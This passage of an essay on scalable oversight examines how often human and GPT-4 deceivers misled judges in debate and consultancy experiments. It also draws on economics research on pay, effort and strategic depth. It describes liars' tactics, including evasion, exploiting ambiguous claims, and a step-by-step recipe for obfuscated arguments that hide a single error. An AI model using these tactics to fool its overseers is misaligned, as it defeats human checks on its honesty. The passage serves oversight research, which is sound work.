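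Judges gained even more advice. They learned to ask for passages from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned, and to confront the consultant with a version of events in which the other answer was right. The results therefore come from judges who knew this group's tricks, and a judge new to them would presumably do worse.

### How often the lies worked

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Success rate of the dishonest side | Judge's average score |
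|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 16% | −0.89 |
| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 40% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 22% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 13% | −1.16 |

If half of the human consultants were honest, judges must have believed the honest ones about 88% of the time. Judges therefore believed roughly 64% of all consultants, even though they knew that half were defending a false answer.

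Consultancy looks worse by the judges' scores than by its 74% accuracy. A judge's score was the same logarithm, here of the probability the judge assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who declared 50–50 at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges of human consultants averaged −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of that. They were right three times in four, but even without the penalty they scored no better than if they had always declared 50–50, because some of their wrong verdicts were very confident.

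Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy to key evidence that the judge failed to get from a dishonest consultant. In their example, judges had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story *The Cool War*, sold small arms to Cuban agents. The right answer is that he wanted the Cubans as scapegoats. The false answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, and a real line in the story supports it, in which Pashkov welcomes any disturbance close to the United States. In the debate, this line helped bring the judge to 70% confidence in the false answer. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99% for the right answer. In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant relied on the same line, and the judge did not reach the right answer.

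### GPT-4 was a worse liar than the students

GPT-4 misled judges in only 13% of its dishonest consultancies. Judges were less accurate when it was honest (74%) than when it was lying (87%), perhaps because clumsy lies are easier to recognise than truths that are clumsily argued. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. Judges rated its responses to its opponent's arguments 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the human debaters. They also found that a dishonest GPT-4 might give away the right answer if they asked it to summarise the whole story.

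The comparison slightly favored the human consultants. Michael and colleagues prompted the model to persuade the judge and never concede, and showed it two sample sessions, but they also told it to support everything it said with evidence. The human consultants had practiced for months and had colleagues who discussed when to deny that evidence existed.

The researchers infer from these results that as debaters become more skilled, judges do better in debate and worse in consultancy. The overall accuracies are only weak evidence for this, since neither GPT-4 figure differs significantly from either human one. But people misled 40% of judges and GPT-4 misled 13%, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance, even with only about 40 or 50 dishonest sessions on each side. The people were therefore better deceivers than GPT-4 as prompted in 2023, though that is a low standard for judging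 later models.

### Is the ten-point difference convincing?

Sceptics have pointed out that the study had four conditions and reported a significant difference between only two of them, at p = 0.04 and without correcting for multiple comparisons. The difference is based on few wrong verdicts, 24 in 154 debates and 25 in 96 consultancies, and a rough 95% interval for it runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. The consultancies also began later than the debates, in June, after the mix of participants had changed. When Michael and colleagues adjusted for which judge decided each session, the result barely stayed significant (p = 0.0487).

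The researchers replied that the human comparison was the one they had set out to test, and that the sample was bound to be small because each human debate took about two hours of people's time. They also defended consultancy as a strong baseline, because a persistent judge can keep questioning a consultant until satisfied. This makes lying as a consultant far from trivial, though still easier than lying in a debate.

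The researchers blamed most of the remaining errors in debate on carelessness. Two members of the research team judged 36 human debates between them and got every one right, while the other judges got about 80% of the remaining 118 right. The 84% overall accuracy therefore depends a good deal on who was judging and how much they cared. The researchers conceded that it is difficult to get everyone to try their hardest, even in the same room. This applies to the deceivers too, and if they held back, the 16% error rate would be an underestimate.

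*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare debate with consultancy. It proposes comparing how strongly the judge believes a truthful agent and a lying one. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the measure is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A higher number means that an agent gains more by telling the truth. If we use shares of verdicts in place of probabilities, the human consultancies score roughly log(0.88) − log(0.40) = 0.79 and the human debates log(0.84) − log(0.16) = 1.66. Debate's advantage looks larger on this measure than the ten-point difference in accuracy suggests, though the sample is no bigger. Some later work has also favored debate, including *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, where people judging AI advisers did 4–10% better with debate.

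I find the ranking believable but the size of the gap very uncertain. The 40% figure is more useful for judging upper bounds, because it shows how much one dishonest adviser can achieve without a bonus for lying.

### Researchers who played the liars

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters were mostly researchers and contractors who understood the answer, unlike the judges.

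Everyone involved wanted to know whether the rules could be beaten. If honest debaters won reliably, the team planned to attack harder, with more difficult questions, outside attackers or a bounty. When a lie worked, the team isolated the trick, wrote a rule against it and started again. They wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. Judges in the New York debates were right 84% of the time, which would have missed that target, although flawed questions limited the best possible accuracy there to about 92.5%.

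In early free-form debates, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the truth, largely because the liars were evasive. In one exchange about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied. The liar understood the question but pretended not to, and asked another in return. In response, the team made both sides state short claims and objections, then limited the next round to one disputed claim.

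Liars then exploited the vagueness of short claims. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does sink, or the ice together with its air, whose total displacement doesn't rise. The liar chose whichever meaning protected the step the honest debater attacked. The researchers responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when it made the original statement. The copy has no information about which step is under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. People can't be copied, so the researchers had to approximate this by replaying part of the debate or bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds.

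Another tactic was to keep steering the debate back to the same pointless question so that it never ended. The team countered this by deducting a small part of a debater's score for choosing where to go next. Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains the lost points by reaching it, while a dishonest debater with no real mistake to find keeps losing points.

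By August 2020 the team wanted new opponents. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for people who were good at physics, "very good at argumentation and deception", and convinced that a dishonest strategy should win. These criteria were well suited to finding skilled deceivers, but the pay on offer, $30 an hour for at least five hours a week over two months or more, was for trained honest debaters. The post mentioned prizes for dishonest wins only as a possible later step.

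### The lie they could not stop

What remained was the long argument whose faulty step neither debater can find, which the researchers called an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that works even in formal logic. Take a false claim F, and choose some statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true. Then argue:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these steps is wrong. If A is true, the second step fails, and if A is false, the first one does. But neither debater knows whether A is true, so the honest debater can't tell which step to attack. The liar can defend each step the same way, with a new uncertain statement, which gives four steps, one of them wrong. After five rounds of splitting, there are 32 steps and still only one error. An honest debater who has to guess will find it about 3% of the time.

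Distrusting long arguments wouldn't reliably protect judges, because honest arguments about physics can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano mapped parts of two honest arguments and had about 30 steps in each with less than half of the argument mapped. At the ends of the branches, the debaters disagreed most over a step that one was almost 100% sure of and another was 96% sure of. A judge who doesn't know the subject can't be expected to settle a disagreement that small.

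The method takes little effort for the liar to use but a lot for the honest debater to counter, so extra effort by the honest debater may not help. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, but their evidence was informal. They had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, and Barnes told AXRP that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the method works. Michael and colleagues had little trouble with the method, perhaps because their debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story.

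Theorists have since tried to fix this problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed rules under which an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one, if certain stability assumptions hold. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to debate under such rules. They report that the incentives were misaligned, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

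### What a long search adds

The OpenAI team would have reached a different conclusion if it had stopped earlier. Its liars might have looked beaten after the rule against evasion was introduced, until they began to exploit ambiguity. They might have looked beaten again after cross-examination was added. A low rate of deception at either point would have shown only that the liars had not yet found the next tactic. A capable model could continue this search through far more debates than any group of people could.

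Besides having time, these liars knew the theory behind the rules, and Irving and others had already warned that some honest strategies might be impossible to compute. The team also deliberately favoured the liar in places, for instance by letting the dishonest debater choose which objection the next round would cover. A freelancer with as much time but none of this knowledge might never have found the obfuscated argument.

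On the AXRP podcast, the host asked how anyone could trust a set of rules just because people had failed to break it. Barnes did not expect strong assurance, but hoped for arguments that particular rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategies. Such an argument would support an upper bound better than many more failed attempts to deceive judges would.

### Differences that cannot be separated

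| | Freelance writers, 2022 | New York debaters, 2023 | OpenAI debaters, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Good writers, chosen by a trial | Mostly competitive debaters | Understood the physics and often the theory of debate |
| Practice | Vote counts between rounds of writing | Months of sessions, with results and group reviews | Repeated attacks, with new rules after each success |
| Questions from the judge | None | In every round | In some early debates |
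| Reward for deceiving | $0.50 or $0.75 per vote | A place on a leaderboard | Mainly the discovery of a flaw |
| What else the judge had | Timed access to the story | Only the passages quoted | Their own grasp of physics |

The New York group changed most of its setup between its 2022 and 2023 studies. The new deceivers were more skilled, had more practice and worked for rank instead of a bonus. The judges could now question them but could no longer open the story. Michael and colleagues say these changes make the absolute accuracies incomparable. The fall in wrong verdicts, from about 28% in the single-turn study to 16%, therefore does not mean that debaters are worse at lying than freelancers. The honest debaters had also improved and could answer a lie in their next speech.

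The physics debates differed from the short-story debates in subject as well as in the debaters' skill and motive. Obfuscated arguments may have appeared in the physics debates because the liars searched harder, or because a chain of physical reasoning has more places to hide a mistake than a short story does. Nobody has tested these explanations separately by giving the OpenAI debaters a science fiction story, or by giving the New York students six months to break the rules on a physics problem.

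The clearest comparison is between debate and consultancy in the 2023 study, which used the same pool of people and the same scoring for both. Removing the honest opponent raised the liars' success rate from 16% to 40%. The freelancers' arguments always appeared beside an argument for the true answer, so without one they might have misled judges as often as the debaters did alone. The effect of motive is even harder to isolate, because none of these experiments had the same people deceive for different rewards.

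## Does paying more make people try harder?

None of these early experiments varied what the same deceivers could earn, but economists and psychologists have varied pay for dozens of other tasks. Ability changes little within a session, so a larger bonus b can affect the share of judges misled, S(a, e), only through effort e:

dS/db = ∂S/∂e × de/db

Here de/db is the extra effort people make for a larger bonus, and ∂S/∂e is how much that effort adds to the share of judges misled. If either is close to zero, raising the bonus barely changes that share. *The Importance of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation for Measuring IQ* (2013) separates the same two effects for test-taking. In that experiment, pay led people to spend more time on the questions, which raised their scores.

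### When money governs what people do

Economists who run experiments nearly always pay by results. Much of the reasoning comes from Vernon Smith, who won a Nobel prize for work on experimental methods. In *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) and a longer paper of 1982, Smith developed a theory of "induced value", which explains when an experimenter can use money to give people a goal, whatever goals they brought with them. It requires that:

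- people always want more of the reward,
- the reward depends on what they do, by a rule they know and understand,
- the reward outweighs everything else they care about in the task, such as the strain of thinking, boredom or the wish to look good.

Economists call the last condition dominance. A fee for turning up fails the second condition, because people receive it whatever they do.

The freelance writers of 2022 presumably wanted more money, but about 70% of their earnings came from a flat $18 per story, which rewarded them for finishing stories quickly. A writer who needed 50 minutes instead of an hour raised their base pay from $18 to $21.60 an hour without misleading anyone. The bonus for false answers did depend on deception, although the writers were not certain which answers were false. It is much harder to say whether that bonus was large enough to outweigh their other motives.

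The New York debaters competed for a place on a leaderboard. Smith thought such points could replace money in simple tasks, but that their value was likely to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs". Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, quote this passage and doubt that it holds everywhere. Smith based this view on long, repetitive market experiments, where people get bored. Competitive debaters are less likely to get bored arguing about a science fiction story with a live opponent.

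### How hard a person works for a given bonus

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, use a standard model of effort that is simple enough to test. A person who makes e units of effort earns a piece rate p for each unit, plus a non-monetary reward s that covers pride, duty and enjoyment. Effort has a cost c(e), and each further unit costs more than the last. The person chooses e to maximise

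(s + p)e − c(e)

and therefore stops when

s + p = c′(e).

People work until the bonus from one more minute, plus any satisfaction it brings, equals the burden of that minute, including tiredness and whatever they could have earned elsewhere. A higher piece rate always raises effort in this model, but only slightly if the burden rises steeply with each extra minute.

DellaVigna and Pope tested the model on 9,861 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys as many times as they could in ten minutes. Everyone received $1, and each of 18 groups had a different additional reason to try.

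| Bonus | Average number of points |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 40 cents, whatever the score | 1,602 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |

A bonus worth a cent or two in total added 362 points. Raising the bonus from about 20 cents to more than $2 added only 146. DellaVigna and Pope fitted the model to three of these groups and estimated an elasticity of 0.03, so a 10% larger reward per point raises effort by about 0.3%. The fitted model predicted 2,116 points for the 4-cent group, close to the actual 2,132.

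The table also supports Smith's second condition. An unconditional 40 cents added 81 points, while a piece rate that paid out half as much added 508.

Much of the improvement came from people who would otherwise have hardly tried. In the group without a bonus, 20% scored below 1,000 points, compared with less than 8% under any piece rate. Similarly, Camerer and Hogarth found in 74 studies comparing levels of pay that going from no performance pay to a little changed average results more often than going from a little to a lot. Where pay had an effect, it often narrowed the spread of results, probably because fewer people answered without thinking.

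The elasticity of 0.03 should not be applied to writers. The key-pressers were limited by how fast their fingers could move and by a ten-minute session, whereas a writer can easily spend twice as long on an argument. The pattern of large gains from the first few cents and small gains after that is more likely to carry over.

One of DellaVigna and Pope's groups earned no bonus but expected to see how they ranked against others, much as on a leaderboard. Two more groups received only encouragement, such as a request to try as hard as they could. All three scored 15% to 21% more than the unpaid group, while the bonus of 1 cent per 1,000 points raised scores by 24%. The New York leaderboard therefore probably had some effect, but on a dull task even a tiny bonus has raised scores more than a ranking.

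### Can a small bonus backfire?

In *Pay Enough – Or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a university entrance test. They picked questions on which scores should depend mostly on effort. Each student received 60 shekels (about $17) for taking part. One group was paid nothing more, and the other three were paid an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels (about 3, 29 or 86 US cents) per correct answer.

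| Pay per correct answer | Average correct (of 50) | Students with fewer than 16 correct (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 |

Students on the lowest rate did worse than those who earned nothing extra, though the evidence for this difference is weak by the usual standard (p = 0.09). Many students on the lowest rate seem to have refused to take part seriously, as eight of the 40 got no answers right. Without the students who scored below 16, the averages were 30.7 for the lowest rate and 33.1 for no extra pay, and the difference was not significant.

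A second experiment had a similar result. High-school students went door to door in pairs to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, those who kept 1% collected 154, and those who kept 10% collected 219. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that the offer of money changes how people see a task. This apparently violates Smith's dominance condition, which assumes that adding pay leaves people's other motives unchanged.

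The larger key-pressing experiment did not reproduce the effect. Assuming that a payment of 1 cent per 1,000 points would not change the workers' other motives, the model predicted an average of 1,893 points, and the workers scored 1,883. The 208 academic experts who forecast this result were too pessimistic. On average, they expected a score about 12% below what the incentive alone should produce, and about 35% of them expected workers to score lower with the tiny bonus than with no bonus. In Haifa, 46 of 53 students were too optimistic about a small bonus. They earned a shekel for each correct answer by a partner and chose to give the partner a tenth of it, which on average lowered the partner's score.

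Other evidence is divided too. In an interview in The MIT Press Reader, *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, researchers who had repeated the classic experiment on this question reported no evidence that pay undermines enjoyment, and said that small samples had weakened earlier studies. But Chao's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (2017) reported a case in which incentives reduced motivation, and Holzmeister and colleagues replicated the result in 2024.

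This is unlikely to have harmed the 2022 writing experiments. The average bonus was about two-fifths of base pay, too large to seem insulting, and writers had to submit something to collect the $18. Adding a token payment to the New York debates would be riskier, because the students there already argued for fun.

### When more effort improves the work

The most common result in Camerer and Hogarth's review was that pay made no difference to average performance, sometimes because people were already trying hard and sometimes because trying harder didn't help them do better.

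One of the studies they describe, by Libby and Lipe, shows that the effect of pay can depend on the task. People studied a list of 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company's accounts. Some received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents per correct item, with a further $5 for the top five. Those paid per correct item worked about three minutes longer. When they had to recall the checks from memory, they produced 12.0 on average, compared with 9.8 for the flat-fee group. The gap was smaller when people only had to recognise the checks on a new list, with scores of 16.3 and 15.8.

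Camerer and Hogarth found that pay helped most often with memory, routine clerical work and judgments that improve with careful tracking of past results. It sometimes hurt performance on tasks that called for an unusual idea. In two studies of puzzles such as the water-jug problem, where solvers must drop the obvious method to find the answer, people who could earn money took longer to solve them. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that these people worked harder at the wrong approach. In another study, participants predicted which students had won honours and were given a formula that was right 70% of the time. Those without a bonus mostly followed the formula and got 66% right, while those with a bonus more often trusted their own judgment and got 63% right.

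Camerer and Hogarth did not select their 74 studies systematically, and they expected many of the harmful effects to be controversial. But other reviewers, whose work they summarise, came to similar conclusions. Bonner, Young and Hastie found that pay often improved performance in tasks such as spotting typing errors, but almost never in problem-solving. Jenkins and colleagues found 47 studies with suitable data, of which 41 measured how much people produced and only six measured how well. Pay clearly raised quantity but had a weak effect on quality.

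In two experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2009, Mason and Watts also found that workers did more tasks when the pay was higher, but did not do them better. Workers who earned more thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more motivated than those who earned less. *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* reports that performance pay strongly increased the amount of work, with no difference between high and low rates.

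Bonuses can improve quality, though. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) asked 1,000 workers to find 20 spelling errors planted in a short article. Base pay was $0.50. Some workers were offered another $1 for finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers had found, and they caught 1.3 more errors on average than workers offered no bonus. Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks and found that workers who spent longer did better only on the tasks where bonuses improved the work. They call these tasks "effort-responsive".

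The size of the bonus relative to base pay can also explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. One group of researchers offered a 3-cent bonus on top of 30 cents and saw little effect, perhaps because the bonus was too small for workers to care about. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* reports that the size of the bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But every bonus in that experiment was several times the base pay, so even the smallest may have been enough to get the workers' best effort.

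One result from Ho and colleagues seems to contradict Mason and Watts. An unconditional extra $1 improved proofreading as much as the bonus for good work did. Their explanation is that the workers didn't know how good their work had to be for the researchers to accept it, and tried harder to protect a larger payment. Mason and Watts had trained their workers, who may have had a clearer idea of what was good enough. The 2022 writers had also gone through training, as well as a trial, so raising their $18 fee would probably have brought in more applicants without making the lies any better.

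Nobody has published a test of whether more effort makes deceptive writing more persuasive, although one would be cheap to run. Researchers would log the minutes each writer spent on each false argument and check whether the arguments that took longer won more votes. They would have to compare arguments for the same answer, because writers may also take longer over answers that are hard to defend.

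Such a test is needed even when rewards are very large. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave students in Nairobi problems that provoke well-known errors of reasoning, such as ignoring how common something is. Students at the highest stakes, who could win more than a month's income, spent about 40% longer on the problems than others did, but their answers were only slightly better, if at all. In the formula above, de/db was clearly positive and the return to effort was close to zero.

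Large rewards may even make people perform worse. The consultancy Zviran summarises a study in which 87 people in Madurai, India, played games that required motor skill, creativity or concentration. They were offered 4, 40 or 400 rupees for reaching a target, and the largest sum was nearly five months' pay. The groups offered 4 and 40 rupees did about equally well, and the group offered 400 did worse. Each group had only about 29 people, so the study is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a reason not to assume that people will deceive best when offered the largest prize.

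Differences in ability can also outweigh differences in pay. In *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*, Rydval and Ortmann reanalyzed the individual scores from Haifa. The largest gap between the median scores of any two pay groups was 13 correct answers. The middle half of the scores in the group that earned 1 shekel also spanned 13, and scores in the two best-paid groups ranged from 16 to 50. Rydval and Ortmann attribute the spread within a group to ability. Some of it may be effort, since people on the same pay don't all try equally hard, but effort probably doesn't explain most of it. An experimenter with a fixed budget may therefore gain more by choosing better deceivers than by raising the bonus.

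### What four more minutes were worth to a writer

The pay scheme in the single-turn study is simple enough that we can calculate what a more careful lie would have earned. Parrish and colleagues estimated that each story took a writer about an hour. Writers produced 14.2 arguments per story on average, or about one every four minutes. If reading the story took half of that hour, writers had about two minutes per argument to choose quotations and write.

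Suppose that a writer spends four more minutes on an argument for a false answer, and that this raises each judge's chance of choosing the answer by ten percentage points. Five judges vote and each vote is worth $0.50, so the expected gain is

5 × 0.10 × $0.50 = $0.25.

The extra four minutes of work pay $3.75 an hour, while starting another story pays $18 an hour before any bonus and about $25 with the average bonus. Upwork's fees reduce all three rates.

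The effort model gives the point at which a writer interested only in money would stop. At $18 an hour, a minute is worth $0.30. If P is the chance that a judge chooses the false answer, another minute on the argument pays only as long as

5 × $0.50 × dP/dt ≥ $0.30,

which means that it must raise P by at least 12 percentage points. Four extra minutes would have to add 48 points. False answers won roughly 27% of the votes, so this would mean going from 27% to 75% in four minutes. For a true answer, at $0.10 a vote, each minute would have to add 60 points.

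The two-turn study offered $0.75 per vote for a false answer, but only three judges voted. Raising the chance of winning each vote by ten percentage points was therefore worth 22.5 cents, slightly less than before. The single-turn study would have needed a bonus of $2.40 per vote, nearly five times the actual rate, for the four minutes to pay as well as another story.

This also makes the writers' habit of using fewer than three quotations look more reasonable. Each additional quotation was associated with 4.2 points more support from judges. Even if the quotation caused the whole increase, it earned the writer only about 10 cents, which at $18 an hour pays for 21 seconds of searching. Writers who stopped at two quotations may have been lazy, or they may have worked out that a third wasn't worth the time.

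The calculation depends on several assumptions. The ten-point gain is only an illustration, because nobody measured what extra time achieved, and the first extra minute probably helps more than the fourth. The calculation also assumes that the writer has another story to start. Parrish and colleagues assigned stories in rounds, with at most 26 per writer, so someone who had finished a round would have given up leisure or another client's work instead. The extra effort would be worthwhile only if that time was worth less than $3.75 an hour, which is unlikely for people who could earn about $20. Finally, the calculation assumes that the writer was sure the answer was false. A writer who thought it equally likely to be true would expect $0.30 per vote, so the extra work would pay $2.25 an hour.

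It also leaves out every motive except money. Freelancers depend on their reputation with clients, these writers may have hoped for more work from the university, and many people take pride in a well-made argument. In the model, all of these motives belong to s. They must have mattered, because graders gave the false arguments fairly high marks even though extra care paid so poorly. The proofreading experiment shows how strong such motives can be. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed base pay to anyone who found a single error, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer errors. Fear of having their work rejected had been improving their results about as much as a $1 bonus.

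However, reputation and pride don't necessarily lead writers to produce the most effective lie. They encourage writers to submit work that a client will recognise as good, which is also what the trial they had passed rewarded. Once a writer has met that standard, only the bonus could give them a reason to look for an argument that would mislead two more judges.

### Which parts of a lie could pay improve?

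Some of the work of deception resembles the tasks in which pay has reliably helped. A deceiver has to search the story for lines that seem to support the false answer, remember where the damaging passages are, and check that the argument doesn't contradict something an opponent could quote. This is close to recall and proofreading, and more time should improve it. A writer with more incentive might have reread the question and noticed that the argument about the retired pilot's gold watch left out his behaviour at the banquet.

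Other parts of the work depend on having an idea. The writer who took the plural "masters" as a sign of bounty hunters found a use for a detail that most readers would overlook. The OpenAI debaters found the obfuscated argument only after months of attacking their own rules. The puzzle studies suggest that a bonus may not produce such ideas within an hour, and might even keep people trying the obvious approach. But those puzzles have one correct solution, while there are many ways to mislead a judge. A writer with more time can draft three lies and keep the best, which should help even without special insight, as long as the writer can tell which lie judges will believe.

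Skill is harder to improve with a bonus than any other part of performance. Camerer and Hogarth compare it to capital, which people build up over days or years of practice and bring to an experiment. They estimate that one earlier session of the same task can help as much as raising the pay threefold or more. They add that laboratory studies may understate the effect of pay over longer periods, because people who expect a reward for months have a reason to practise and seek advice. A bonus for misleading judges might therefore have achieved more in the New York debates, which ran for half a year, than in the two rounds of writing in the two-turn study.

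These results make it hard to establish an upper bound by raising the bonus until deception stops improving. Suppose judges fall for 27% of false answers whether writers earn $0.50 or $1 per vote. The writers may have reached the limit of their ability, but they may also have had no reason to change what they did, because the extra four minutes wouldn't be worth it until the bonus reached $2.40.

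## Does paying more make people more strategic, and more willing to lie?

Unlike a person looking for spelling errors, a deceiver faces a judge who expects lies and, in a debate, a rival who is looking for them. A good lie therefore depends partly on guessing what those people will think. More money might make a deceiver guess more carefully, and it might also overcome a reluctance to lie. Economists have mostly studied these two effects separately. Higher pay has made people think further ahead in several experiments, while its effect on lying seems to depend on whether anyone could find out they lied.

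### How many steps ahead?

Economists describe strategic thinking in levels. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and, in most models, chooses at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to a level-0 opponent, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. In a consultancy, a level-1 consultant would quote whichever line best supports the false answer, assuming the judge will take it at face value. The New York judges learned to ask about parts of the story that the consultant hadn't mentioned. A level-2 consultant would expect this and have harmless passages from those parts ready.

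Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2023), in *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, tested whether pay raises a person's level, using games in which each level leads to a different choice. In the harder of their two games, both players pick one of four actions without seeing the other's choice. They then earn these points:

| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 | Other plays 4 |
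|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Action 4 is a mistake, because action 3 earns more whatever the other player does. A level-1 player, who treats the other's choice as random, picks action 3, which earns 40 points on average. A level-2 player expects action 3 and replies with action 2, for 70 points. A level-3 player expects action 2 and replies with action 1. Two players who reason the game through both choose action 1 and get 40 points each. The easier game has slightly different payoffs and takes only two steps to solve. In that game, actions 3 and 4 are both mistakes, action 2 is the level-1 choice, and action 1 is the full solution.

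Each point gave a player a one percent chance of winning a prize instead of a flat $2. The prize was $22 for some people and $2.50 for others, so ten extra points were worth $2 to the first group and 5 cents to the second. The researchers recruited 1,714 people online, and each played one game once for money, after two practice rounds without feedback. The researchers varied the two players' prizes separately, and everyone knew the other player's prize. The table shows what people chose when the other player's prize was $2.50.

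| Game | Own prize | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | $2.50 | 31.9% | 39.7% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 66 seconds |
| Easier | $22 | 49.8% | 35.1% | 9.5% | 5.7% | 82 seconds |
| Harder | $2.50 | 14.2% | 32.4% | 42.7% | 10.8% | 55 seconds |
| Harder | $22 | 13.7% | 42.9% | 37.4% | 5.9% | 94 seconds |

People playing for the larger prize thought for longer and made fewer outright mistakes. In the easier game, they were about 20 percentage points more likely to find the full solution. In the harder game, more of them reached level 2, but the share reaching level 3 was no higher. People who spent longer on the harder game were not noticeably more likely to choose action 1.

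This could mean that the third step was too hard for most people, however much they were paid. But the frequencies in the table also allow another explanation, which is that a player would have earned more by stopping at level 2 than by reasoning one step further. Against the people who played the harder game for $2.50, action 2 would have earned 48 points on average and action 1 only 34. Action 1 pays best against action 2, but about a third of these opponents chose action 2, while 43% chose action 3. In both games, the larger prize moved people towards the action that paid best against their actual opponents.

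A deceiver is in a similar position. The best lie is one step ahead of the judge. A lie prepared for a much more suspicious judge may work less well, for example because it answers an objection the judge would never have thought of. Good deceivers therefore need to understand the judge accurately as well as reason through many steps. People playing for the higher pay of $22 also predicted their opponents' choices more accurately, but opponents playing for $22 were harder to predict. If judges also earn more for being right, deceivers may find it harder to anticipate them.

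These results come from games with four options in which players could see every payoff. In a debate, a deceiver has to work out the options as well as the opponent's likely reply. Higher pay did less to produce full solutions in the harder game, so it may do even less in a debate, though nobody has tested this.

### Why money might buy another step

Alaoui and Penta offer an explanation in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*. They assume that people act as if they weigh the cost of each further step of reasoning against its benefit. A person takes step k as long as

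v(k) ≥ c(k),

where c(k) is the mental cost of the step and v(k) is its value. As *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* explains, this value is essentially the most that another step could add to the person's payoff. Higher stakes raise v but leave c unchanged, so people should think further.

In the model, a person's choice can also reflect fewer steps of reasoning than they have worked through. Someone who understands three steps may still play at level 2 because they expect a level-1 opponent. A weak lie may therefore come from a deceiver who could have done better but underestimated the judge.

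Alaoui and Penta tested the model with a variant of a game in which each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that amount, plus a bonus for naming exactly one less than the other player. The obvious choice is 20, but a player who expects the other to name 20 should name 19, and each further step of reasoning lowers the number by one. Raising the bonus led people to choose lower numbers, as the model predicts. But a larger bonus also makes undercutting the other player a better gamble relative to the safe choice of 20, so some people may have picked a lower number without reasoning any further. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves avoided this problem by changing the prize but not the points, so their experiment is a better test of higher pay.

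### Pay compared with experience

Players in those experiments had almost no chance to learn. In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) observed people over many rounds of a game that comes closer to deception. The game models a problem from China's planned economy. A government planner who sees a firm produce a lot will set it a tougher target, so a productive firm may do better by producing less and passing for an unproductive one. Some of the players were students, and others were managers who had experienced such planning in their jobs.

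Players with five times the usual pay were significantly more strategic at the start. After that, play developed in much the same way whatever the pay, moving slowly towards the outcome in which the planner cannot tell the two kinds of firm apart, without reaching it. The managers played more strategically when the instructions mentioned firms and planners than when they described the game in abstract terms, but the wording made hardly any difference to the students.

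Higher pay therefore seems to have partly made up for beginners' lack of experience. This suggests it would have affected the freelancers more than the New York debaters, who had months of practice. A fivefold increase would have raised the bonus in the single-turn study from $0.50 to $2.50 per vote, just above the $2.40 at which, on the earlier assumptions, extra care would have become worthwhile. The result for managers also suggests that people deceive better in familiar settings. Someone who has spent years negotiating or cross-examining witnesses may recognise an opportunity in a debate that a better-paid student would miss.

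### The price of a lie

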